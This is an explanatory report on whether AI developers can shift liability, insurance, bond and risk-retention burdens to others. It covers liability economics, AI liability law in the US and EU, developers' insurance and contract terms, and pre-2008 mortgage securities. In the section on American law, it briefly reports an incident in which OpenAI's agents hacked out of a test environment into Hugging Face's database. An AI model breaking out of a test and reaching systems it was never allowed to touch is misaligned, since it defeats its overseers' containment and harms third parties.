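# Can AI developers hedge away liability and bonding requirements?

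## What bearing the loss means, and four ways to pass it on

AI developers can harm people who never dealt with them, and some proposals would control that risk through financial obligations. A developer would have to pay for the damage its systems do, buy insurance against it, deposit a sum in advance, or keep part of the risk on its own books. The hope is that a company with a lot to lose will spend more on safety. But a company that would owe money after an accident can often arrange for someone else to owe it instead, and the obligation may then not change how the company behaves. Economists worked out most of the relevant theory for drivers, chemical plants and nuclear power stations well before anyone applied it to AI.

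### Why a firm that pays takes care

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and it has two main forms. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes an accident, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005) describes negligence as the dominant form; courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

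Suppose an AI accident would cost $100bn and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $300m a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. (These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates.) The precaution would reduce expected harm from $1bn a year to $500m. That saves society more than the precaution costs, so it is worth taking. A strictly liable firm that would really pay the whole $100bn would also take it, because its expected liability would fall by the same $500m a year.

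Few firms would lose the whole amount. Their decision turns on net exposure, which is what the firm itself loses if the harm occurs, after everything that others will pay on its behalf. Leaving aside any dislike of risk, the firm takes the precaution if

fall in probability × net exposure > cost of the precaution

In the example, the precaution is worth taking if 0.5% of the firm's net exposure is more than $300m, which requires a net exposure above $60bn. So a firm can have enough reason to be careful without bearing the whole loss. But a firm with partial exposure will take cheap precautions and skip expensive ones. If it stands to lose $20bn, halving the risk saves it $100m a year in expected losses, so it would pay $90m to do that but not $300m.

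A firm needs less net exposure to make it careful under a negligence rule than under strict liability. If the courts treat the $300m precaution as due care, a firm that takes it owes nothing after an accident, whereas a strictly liable firm would still face a 0.5% chance of paying. Under negligence, skipping the precaution therefore has an expected cost of 1% of the firm's net exposure each year, so a net exposure above $30bn is enough to make the firm take it.

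The drawback of negligence is that it can keep a firm in a business it should leave. Say the activity earns $600m a year before any spending on safety. The precaution costs $300m and still leaves $500m of expected harm, so the activity costs society $800m and ought to stop. A strictly liable firm with enough assets would stop. Under negligence, the firm spends $300m on care, owes nothing for accidents and keeps the other $300m. Shavell proves generally that negligence can produce the right level of care but leaves too much of the activity. Negligence also requires a court to work out which precautions were worth their cost, while strict liability requires it only to measure the harm.

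Lawsuits collect money after the harm, from whatever the firm has at that point. Other rules set requirements before any harm occurs. Compulsory insurance makes a firm buy a stated amount of cover before it may operate. A posted bond is money or security that the firm hands over in advance and forfeits if the harm occurs. Under risk retention, whoever creates a risk must keep a stated share of it and may sell the rest.

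### When the firm cannot pay

All this assumes that the firm can pay. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are less than the damages a court could award. In the model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), liability above a firm's assets affects its decisions only as much as liability equal to its assets, since the firm loses everything in either case. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100m in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on the plant's safety, and it may build the plant even when it shouldn't.

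A firm with $20bn is in the same position as the utility. Halving the risk saves it $100m a year, so it skips the $300m precaution. It also puts the expected cost of an accident at $200m a year (1% of $20bn) when the true figure is $1bn, so any activity that earns more than $200m a year looks profitable. Whether real AI developers could pay damages on this scale is a separate question.

One small effect partly offsets this. Precautions are slightly cheaper for a firm that an accident would bankrupt, because victims could otherwise have claimed that money. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this matters less as accidents become rarer. In the example, it is worth a negligible $1.5m a year.

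Such a firm will not buy full insurance voluntarily either, which is the case for making it compulsory. Full cover for a careful firm would cost $500m a year at a fair price, and four-fifths of that premium would pay for the $80bn that the firm could never have paid anyway. Including the precaution, the firm would spend $800m a year to remove an expected loss of $200m. In Shavell's model, a firm in this position never buys cover if it is indifferent to risk, and a risk-averse firm buys it only once its assets exceed a critical level.

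Like thin assets, the chance of escaping liability altogether limits the loss a firm expects to bear. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, writes that a firm may escape because victims cannot identify it or because suing costs too much. Suppose a firm could pay $100bn, but victims could trace the harm to it only half the time. It would expect to lose $50bn when an accident happens, which is below $60bn, so it would skip the precaution too. Trout points out that the prospect of a government bailout has a similar effect.

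### Four ways to pass the loss on

A firm may happen to be poor. It can also deliberately reduce its net exposure through a financial hedge, insurance, an indemnity or its corporate structure.

A hedge is a contract or position that gains when the firm's required exposure loses. Suppose a retention rule makes the developer keep 5% of a $100bn loss, or $5bn. That share gives the firm only a weak incentive to reduce the risk, since halving it saves just $25m a year. Now the firm pays a bank a fixed fee for a contract that yields $5bn if the accident occurs. The firm still holds its 5% and can prove that to a regulator, but its net exposure is zero, so it gains nothing from halving the risk. The same is true of a firm that is liable for the full $100bn and hedges all of it at a fixed price.

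Insurance shifts the loss to an insurer, which pays the firm's liabilities and collects a premium. An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay another's legal losses, often made in a clause of a larger contract. A customer, a supplier or a government might give one to an AI developer. Its price may not be stated anywhere, because the parties have included it in the other terms of the deal.

Corporate structure is the only one of the four that needs no willing counterparty. A parent company puts the dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets, and limited liability ordinarily prevents the subsidiary's victims from collecting from the parent. If the subsidiary holds $2bn, halving the risk is worth $10m a year to it. The victims bear the other $98bn of harm, though they never agreed to and were paid nothing for it. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay.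 Shavell expects this extended liability to reduce risk to the extent that the parent has its own assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does.

A posted bond is harder to dodge in this way, because the company has already handed over the money when the accident happens. But a bond can be too small. If the most the company can lose is a $5bn bond, the precaution is worth $25m a year to it, the same as under the 5% share.

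### Whether the price responds

Transferring the loss to an insurer doesn't necessarily defeat the purpose of making a firm liable, because the price of insurance can depend on what the firm does. Many lawmakers once thought any transfer would. Shavell recounts that Europeans at the start of the nineteenth century would have considered liability insurance immoral, and that the Soviet Union banned it. Yet by 1990 liability insurers were making over 90% of accident-liability payments in the United States, without any obvious damage to the legal system.

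Go back to the firm with $20bn and make it buy full cover. If the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution, a fair premium is $1bn a year without it and $500m with it. The firm's net exposure is zero, and still it saves $500m by spending $300m. It takes the precaution. The condition for care therefore needs another term:

fall in probability × net exposure + fall in the price of cover > cost of the precaution

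If the insurer cannot see the precaution, the premium is $1bn whether or not the firm takes it. Both terms on the left are then zero, so the firm does not take it. Economists call this moral hazard, the fall in care that follows when someone else will bear the loss. Compulsory cover makes matters worse here, because the uninsured firm stood to gain $100m a year from being careful. Shavell shows more generally that compulsory full cover leads to efficient care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they cannot.

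For all four routes, passing on a loss removes the firm's incentive to take care only when the price of passing it on does not depend on the firm's conduct. A hedge at a fixed fee leaves the firm no reason to take care, but one that the bank reprices every year after inspecting the firm might leave it a strong reason. An indemnity may preserve care if the party giving it knows the business well enough to insist on precautions. A subsidiary with too few assets escapes the price when the victims are strangers, because strangers have no way to charge it for the risk, whereas customers do. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, observes that customers consider the harm they expect from a product when deciding whether to buy it, so a firm can charge more for a product they know to be safer.

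An insurer that cannot watch the firm beforehand may investigate after an accident and refuse to pay if the firm skipped an agreed precaution. Shavell treats this as essentially equivalent to adjusting the annual premium. The insurer can also cover only part of the loss. In one of his examples, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 harm from 10% to 7%. A $60,000 policy leaves the injurer with $40,000 to lose, so the precaution reduces his expected loss by $1,200 and he takes it. Partial cover does not work for a firm that lacks the assets to bear the rest of the loss. In the AI example, the uninsured part would have to exceed $60bn.

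Insurance that covers much less than the full harm can still give a judgment-proof firm enough reason to take a precaution, provided the premium depends on the firm's care. Suppose the firm with $20bn buys $50bn of cover at a flat premium of $500m. An accident would still bankrupt it, and it has paid the premium out of the assets it stood to lose, so its gain from the precaution falls slightly, from $100m to $97.5m. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. If the premium instead depends on care, the precaution saves the firm $250m in premium and about $96m in its own expected loss. The total of about $346m is enough to justify taking it.

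Shavell finds that when insurers cannot observe how much care a firm takes, a minimum asset requirement may work better than compulsory insurance, because it does not weaken the incentives of the firms that meet it. Under a rule that admitted only firms with more than $60bn in assets, those firms would take the precaution, but the rule would also exclude every smaller firm, including some whose activity is worth its risk.

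A change in Michigan in 1995 tested whether charging more to insure riskier fuel tanks reduces leaks. Federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations, to show they could pay for leaks. Many states had funds that paid for the cleanup and charged every owner the same fee, typically $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's condition. Michigan's fund became insolvent and closed to new claims, so owners there had to buy private policies. At one large insurer, the base premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, which kept their funds. Leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states, or by over 3,000 in eight years. Owners had cover both before and after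 the change, but afterwards the price depended on the tank. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more than a basic one and saved over $5,300 in premiums, in present value, over thirty years.

The comparison is fairly clean because practically every owner used the state fund where one existed, so careful owners had not sorted themselves into private insurance. Yin and colleagues concede that there are no hard data on unreported leaks, but they doubt that Michigan's owners merely reported fewer, since owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for not reporting and an inspection whenever they removed a tank. It is harder to say how far the result applies beyond fuel tanks, where an insurer can record a tank's age and wall type on a form and leaks are common enough to learn from.

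Other kinds of care are harder to check. An insurer can easily verify that a safety device is in place, but in Shavell's nuclear example it may not know how well the utility trains its operators. Care in AI seems closer to operator training than to the tanks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers, AI researchers and policy specialists, find that most of the risk from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) sits unpriced in existing cyber, professional and general liability policies. A premium that ignores the risk can hardly reward a firm for reducing it. They don't expect the usual remedy, waiting for loss records, to work, because the technology changes faster than the records accumulate. They propose pricing cover on performance tests and on the safeguards a firm has installed, which could make premiums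 reflect care against ordinary failures. It is much less clear whether an insurer could learn much from a test score about a catastrophe with a 1% yearly chance.

### Deterrence and compensation

Rules that make firms pay are meant to deter harm and compensate victims, and people who defend these rules often conflate the two aims. Deterrence requires getting the firm to take the precaution, which depends on how much the firm saves by taking it. Compensation only requires that victims get money, no matter whose it is. In the running example, the two aims produce quite different rankings.

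| Arrangement | Firm's yearly saving from the $300m precaution | Does it take the precaution? | Money available to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, firm with $100bn | $500m | Yes | $100bn |
| Strict liability, firm with $20bn | $100m | No | $20bn |
| 5% retained share | $25m | No | $5bn, plus whatever the holders of the other 95% pay |
| $5bn bond and nothing more | $25m | No | $5bn |
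| Subsidiary with $2bn | $10m | No | $2bn |
| Full hedge at a fixed price | Nothing | No | $100bn, if the counterparty pays |
| Full insurance, flat premium | Nothing | No | $100bn |
| Full insurance, premium follows care | $500m | Yes | $100bn |

Flat-premium insurance pays the victims in full but leaves the yearly chance of an accident at 1%. The firm pays $1bn a year to cover the full expected harm, so it will still drop an activity that earns less than that. But once it goes ahead, it has no financial reason to be careful.

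The state tank funds deliberately put compensation first. William Foskett, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, explained to Yin and colleagues why administrators seldom withheld money from owners who had broken the technical rules: "Assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice." That priority is reasonable when leaking fuel threatens drinking water, but it also leads funds to pay for leaks that better tanks would have prevented.

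Shavell treats compensation and deterrence as separate problems that may call for separate remedies. He suggests that if compulsory cover would make injurers careless, it might be better to insure potential victims and leave injurers' own assets at risk. He later guessed that financial requirements exist mainly because society wants victims paid, and doubted that this was their best justification. In a survey he cites, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid through the American tort system, and the rest went to lawyers and others. On that view, such requirements have to be justified by deterrence, especially for harms too large for anyone to pay.

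Deterrence without compensation is also possible. A firm with enough money to pay a $70bn fine to the treasury would take the precaution to avoid the fine, but if the accident happened anyway, the victims would get none of the money.

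## Who pays for AI harm today: OpenAI, Anthropic and their insurers

An AI developer can pass a loss on to someone else only if the law first makes the developer liable for it. It is still unclear when US courts would do that, although the government has decided to rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe.

### American law

The administration's position hardened in September 2026, after AI researchers warned publicly that the technology might wipe out humanity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the companies could not announce such a danger and also ask the government to relieve them of liability. He refused to give them a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident in which the company's AI agents hacked their way out of a test and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

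*Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, agrees with Bessent that existing liability law will do more than new rules. On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

Existing law may be inadequate for harm caused by AI agents. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil on agents that do things a human would go to prison for: "And yet no one could be liable under current law." Victims can also sue for negligence, which does not require intent. But Eastland finds few precedents on how careful a developer has to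 be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the customer who deployed the agent.

Legal uncertainty weakens deterrence even for a rich company, just as the chance that harm is never traced to it does. In the running example, a strictly liable developer that could pay the whole $100bn would take the $300m precaution only if it thought a court was more than 60% likely to make it pay. With so few precedents, its lawyers might well estimate a lower chance.

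Two proposals in Congress would increase AI developers' liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they had not set reasonable limits on how well their models can hack. The liability would be both civil and criminal, and would extend to the operators of AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill goes further, holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

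The Hawley-Murphy rule is close to negligence, while Trahan's is strict liability. If courts treated the $300m precaution as one of the reasonable limits, a firm would need only $30bn of net exposure to take it under the Hawley-Murphy rule, compared with $60bn under Trahan's. But the Hawley-Murphy rule would apply only to hacking, and courts would have to decide which limits are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

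Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, sees growing support for strict liability but warns that it could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The second effect could occur because a developer that has to pay for harm its customers cause with a model has a reason to run the service itself, where it can monitor use. Congress has passed neither proposal.

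### European law

The EU has clearer rules, and they take effect this month. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though a court may presume either if the claim looks likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

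A manufacturer cannot limit or exclude this liability to the injured person by contract. The directive also drops the 1985 version's option for countries to cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products at €70m or more.

The ban on contracting out of liability protects the victim's claim, but the manufacturer can still insure against that liability or get a business partner to promise reimbursement. The ban therefore does more to compensate victims than to deter harm.

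The directive also leaves out a lot of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, loss of data and damage to their property, except property they use only for work. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. If an AI agent caused a blackout that cost $100bn, mostly in lost production, the directive would not cover most of that cost.

For those losses, victims depend on each country's rules, which usually require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

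### No duty to insure and no general cap

No law in force in the United States or the EU appears to make AI developers carry liability insurance or post a bond against a catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state laws on the most advanced models, require safety plans and incident reports instead.

The most ambitious federal bills rely mainly on a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, each of which would give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could presumably still add its own insurance requirement.

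There is no general cap on developers' liability either. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would have protected developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers published certain technical information.

The administration may be softening slightly on penalties. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for developers that report critical incidents. That would presumably reduce the penalties developers face from regulators but leave victims free to sue.

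### What OpenAI and Anthropic have insured

Developers buy insurance voluntarily, but nowhere near enough for a catastrophe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks. Another of the newspaper's sources said the figure was significantly lower, according to Dey of Reuters. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from copyright lawsuits, which could run to billions.

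Even at $300m, the insurance would barely change OpenAI's incentives in the running example. It would cover 0.3% of a $100bn loss. Taking the precaution would save the company as much as $500m a year without insurance, and a flat-premium policy would reduce that saving by $1.5m.

OpenAI has also discussed using investors' money to set up a captive, an insurance company that it would own. If it put $5bn into one and the captive later paid that sum to victims, OpenAI's shareholders would be $5bn poorer, just as if the company had paid directly. A captive therefore preserves the incentive to take care, up to the sum inside it. But no outside insurer inspects the company or charges it more for carelessness, and Trout would not let companies use pure captives to meet any insurance mandate. If the captive bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, some of the loss would move to an outside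 company.

In September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors who had sued it over copyright. Reports differ on who paid. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic paid from its balance sheet. Sellers (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it. Either way, Anthropic's owners seem to have borne a substantial part of the loss.

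Sellers was reading Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. In the S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic discloses that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

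Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so the warning alone proves little. But it fits a statement by Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at OpenAI's broker, Aon, who told the Financial Times that the insurance sector broadly lacks "enough capacity" for AI model providers.

### What ordinary policies would pay for

Most AI harm so far has been far smaller than a catastrophe, and ordinary business insurance probably covers much of it. Trout picks out three kinds of policy that might pay when someone sues a developer:

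- Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a carelessly built agent gave wrong information, put a bug into code or made a financial transaction in breach of contract.
- Commercial general liability insurance might pay if an agent inside a physical product injured someone or damaged property.
- Cyber insurance might occasionally pay if an agent created a security hole or made a data breach worse.

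Few of these policies mention AI. An insurer could argue that they don't cover harm from it, but courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Trout reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI problems seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations.

Existing policies may not cover a catastrophe. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid, one of the more obvious ways to do $100bn of damage, could be excluded both as a war-like act and as an infrastructure failure.

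Policies also have per-claim limits, which cap what the insurer pays for a single underlying error, however many people sue. In Trout's example, a company with a $5m limit suffers a data breach that affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5m for all 50. A flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of lawsuits that count as one claim.

Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies too. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers have filed for such exclusions this year. Approval allows insurers to add an exclusion but doesn't require it, and policies already in force generally still cover AI, so the effect will depend on whether insurers add exclusions when policies renew. A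 few specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, but only up to $25m to $50m per customer.

CSIS blames the retreat mainly on missing information. Insurers can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its safety controls exist. They also worry that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies at once. Insurance normally works because most policyholders have no claim in a given year, so their premiums pay for those who do. In a failure on that scale, too many would claim at once for premiums to cover the losses.

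CSIS sees this loss of cover as bad news because businesses may avoid AI that they can't insure, and insurers can't set safety conditions for cover they don't sell. The effect on deterrence is more mixed. An uninsured developer that can afford to pay for its losses has more reason to be careful than it would with flat-premium cover, but a poorer company's victims go unpaid. Many of the companies losing cover will be developers' customers, such as a small clinic using a chatbot, which have much less control over how the model behaves.

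### Caps and indemnities in AI contracts

Developers also divide losses with their customers by contract, mostly in their own favour. OpenAI's consumer terms from 2025 offer the service "as is", without promising that it will be accurate. They limit the company's total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from the same year generally set the cap at twelve months' fees. A company that pays $1m a year for a model and loses $50m when the model fails could ordinarily recover at most $1m.

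A liability cap binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who never used the product can still sue the developer for the full harm, and so can a European consumer whose claim falls under the new directive. Developers shift some of this risk to their business customers through indemnities. Under the 2025 terms, a business customer must cover outsiders' claims that arise from data it supplies or from use that breaks the developer's rules. OpenAI's terms also cover claims over applications the customer builds on OpenAI's models.

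A customer's indemnity is worth no more than the customer's assets. If a customer with $5bn owed a full indemnity for the $100bn accident, the developer would still have to pay $95bn, and a developer that could pay that much would still take the precaution. If the harm were $50m, the same customer could cover all of it, leaving the developer with no net loss. Indemnities from customers are therefore more likely to weaken developers' precautions against ordinary accidents than against catastrophes.

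The price of these indemnities depends little on the developer's conduct. Standard terms are the same for careful and careless developers, and few customers can inspect how a company trained its model. A large bank might put some pressure on the developer by negotiating better terms or taking its business elsewhere, while a small firm has little choice but to accept the standard terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to protect business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the service, including its training data. These promises are generally exempt from their liability caps, and Sellers reports that Anthropic discloses uncapped indemnities in its S-1. The loss therefore falls on the company that chose the training data and could most easily have avoided the infringement. For most other harm, CSIS finds that developers' caps shift the risk to the businesses that use the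 models, and from them to consumers.

### Could a developer pay for a catastrophe?

With so little insurance, the money to pay for a catastrophe would have to come mainly from the developer. People disagree about whether the developer would have it.

The largest liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars. By combining several, a company might get $20bn of cover, which Trout takes to be the most the commercial market could provide. In 2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20bn bill on their own, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases, because their ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster or try to get out.

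Trout rates xAI as safer than the other start-ups, partly because of Elon Musk's personal fortune. That rating seems generous, because limited liability would normally let Musk refuse to contribute.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student, argues that no single AI firm is likely to be able to pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. Friedman's reference points are Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125bn of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

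Much of the disagreement comes from the assumed size of the accident. Trout tests firms against $20bn, and Friedman tests them against sums six to 800 times as large. Anthropic's financial position has also changed a great deal since Trout wrote. It had $131bn on hand when it filed its S-1, according to Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

| Damages | Could Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon pay? | Could Anthropic pay (October 2026)? | Could a smaller start-up pay (2025)? |
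|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn (Trout's ceiling for commercial cover) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| $100bn (the running example) | Probably | Yes, with most of its cash | No |
| $125bn (Hurricane Katrina) | Probably | Barely | No |
| $16 trillion (the pandemic in the US) | No | No | No |

So Friedman is right about a pandemic, but probably wrong about a hurricane if the firm is Alphabet or Microsoft.

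A firm that cannot pay for the worst case may still take many precautions against it. Suppose the accident in the running example cost $16 trillion instead of $100bn. Halving a 1% yearly chance of it would be worth $80bn a year to society, but a firm with $131bn to lose would spend only up to $655m a year to do so. The firm would take the $300m precaution but skip any that cost between $655m and $80bn.

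Not all of Anthropic's cash is available to pay victims, either. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn. If an accident bankrupted Anthropic, its suppliers would normally rank equally with the victims as creditors. If suppliers claimed $200bn for broken contracts and victims claimed $100bn, with only the $131bn to divide between them, the victims would get about $44bn.

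The shareholders would lose everything in that case, including expected future profits. Cash is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer has to lose, and may well understate it. Little of that extra value would reach the victims, though. Trout points out that much of what an AI start-up owns is intangible, and that its staff can leave for competitors because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Few buyers would pay much for such a company after a disaster.

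Trout doubts that ability to pay is the main problem. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of an accident, because they believe they are in a race that will decide the future of humanity.

The running example shows how a race could have this effect. Suppose the precaution costs $300m directly and delays a product, which loses the developer another $400m of profit to its rivals. Society loses little from that transfer of profit, so the precaution is still worth taking, but it now costs the developer $700m. A developer with $20bn at stake would save $100m a year by taking the precaution, and one with $80bn at stake would save $400m. Even a developer that would pay the full $100bn would save only $500m, so it would skip the precaution.

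Trout offers only an intuition about the two executives, but developers do acknowledge costs of this kind. Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that delaying or withholding a model for more safety testing could affect its competitive position and customer relationships.

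## Commercial mortgage securities before 2008: first-loss pieces sold on unseen

No law yet makes AI developers keep a share of their own risk, so evidence on what happens to such a share must come from other industries. In the American market for commercial mortgage securities, investors expected a specialist to hold the riskiest part of each deal and therefore to check the loans carefully. In the years before the 2008 crisis, specialists could sell that part without the other investors knowing.

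### Who loses first

Securitisation turns loans into securities. A lender makes loans against offices, shops and hotels. A sponsor, the firm that organises the deal, pools the loans and transfers them to a separate legal entity. The entity pays for the loans by selling securities to investors and passes the borrowers' payments on to those investors.

The securities come in layers, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans of $10m each. The entity sells a senior tranche of $850m, a middle tranche of $100m and a first-loss piece of $50m.

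| Total losses on the loans | First-loss piece loses | Middle tranche loses | Senior tranche loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | $30m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $80m | $50m | $30m | Nothing |
| $200m | $50m | $100m | $50m |

The first-loss piece is 5% of the pool, but its holder bears all of the first $50m of losses. Suppose a closer inspection of the buildings costs $500,000 and prevents $2m of losses. If total losses stay below $50m, the first-loss holder saves the full $2m, so they pay for the inspection. Someone who held 5% of every tranche would save only $100,000, so they would skip it. Once losses pass $50m, the first-loss holder has nothing more to lose, much like a judgment-proof firm.

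### The specialists who checked the loans

Commercial pools need this kind of checking more than residential ones do. The median American deal contained 53 loans, while a pool of home mortgages contains thousands (Levitin and Wachter, 2013, *The Commercial Real Estate Bubble*). A few bad loans can therefore cause large losses. Most of the loans are also non-recourse, so if the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the building but usually has no claim on the borrower's other assets.

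Before 2004, a small group of experienced investors bought the riskiest tranches, called the B-piece. The sponsor asked the rating agencies what ratings to expect, then offered the pool to these buyers before any other investors. The winning bidder reviewed the loans and could insist on "kickouts", the removal of loans it didn't like. The sponsor got final credit ratings and sent a prospectus to the buyers of the safer tranches only after this review.

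Kickouts were expensive for the sponsor, which had usually borrowed to buy the loans and had to keep financing the rejected ones. So sponsors chose loans carefully. The sponsor did not need to keep a stake for this to work, because the B-piece buyer had money at risk and could veto loans. Investors in the safer tranches also benefited from the B-piece buyer's inspection.

### How the exposure drained away

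Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) let B-piece buyers pass on their risk. A CDO is a second securitisation that buys securities from earlier deals instead of loans, and funds the purchases by selling tranches to its own investors. If a specialist sells the $50m first-loss piece to a CDO six months after the original deal, the specialist's net exposure falls to zero, unless it keeps some of the CDO's risk. The CDO's investors then bear the losses, though they had no part in choosing the loans.

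CDOs for commercial property began in 1999 as a source of long-term funding for B-piece buyers. Levitin and Wachter write that from 2004 the traditional specialists began to be outbid by a new kind of buyer, who wanted securities to repackage and sell and cared much less about how the loans would perform. In October 2004 ARCap, a real estate investment trust, warned investors in the safer tranches that the high prices CDOs paid, together with fees for managing the loans, left B-piece buyers with "no investment at risk".

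Lending standards fell over the same years. The share of securitised commercial loans that let borrowers pay only interest rose from 47% in 2004 to 86% in 2007. Some lenders counted rent from leases that nobody had signed yet. Even so, the extra return that investors demanded over US government bonds shrank.

The timing alone doesn't prove that CDOs were to blame, since home lending was deteriorating too. Levitin and Wachter think the main problem was the new buyers' lack of information and expertise, rather than lost exposure, and that conflicts of interest made it worse. If so, forcing those buyers to keep the B-piece would have helped only partly, because investors can become careful more easily than they can become expert.

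*Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?* (Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani, 2019) provides stronger evidence by comparing deals. When more of a deal's first-loss securities passed into CDOs, meaning informed parties had shed more of their exposure, the deal's more senior tranches were significantly more likely to default eventually. The amount sold to affiliated CDOs within 12 months of the deal accounted for the entire effect.

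It makes sense that early sales did the damage. A standard commercial mortgage runs for ten years, with much or all of the principal due at the end, so a buyer that expects to sell within a year has little reason to worry about a loan that will default in year six.

The sales could also have been a symptom of poor loans rather than a cause of defaults. A buyer that discovered its loans were poor would want to sell, so those deals would default more often even if the buyer had checked them as carefully as ever. To separate the two explanations, Ashcraft and colleagues use the fact that some first-loss investors had better access to CDO funding than others, which made it easier for them to sell. If that access was unrelated to the quality of the loans on offer, whether a deal got a buyer that could easily sell was close to random. The harmful effect of selling remained when they relied only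 on these differences in access.

The method assumes that access to the CDO market is unrelated to anything else that affects defaults, which may not be true. If Levitin and Wachter are right, the buyers closest to that market may also have known the least about commercial property, so their deals might have gone badly even if they had kept every security. The 12-month pattern is some evidence against this explanation, since a buyer that knew little about property would presumably choose just as badly if it sold in the third year.

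Ashcraft and colleagues also stress that other market participants could not see that the B-piece buyer had reduced its exposure. Had senior investors known, they could have demanded a higher return or inspected the loans themselves, making it expensive for sponsors to let the buyer leave. The Philadelphia Fed's *Skin in the Game in the CMBS Market* (2018) asks why investors don't insist on an adequate stake themselves if it matters so much. Before 2008, some investors may have thought the B-piece buyer already had one. A contract that pays an AI developer after an accident could be just as hard for outsiders to see, unless the developer had to report it.

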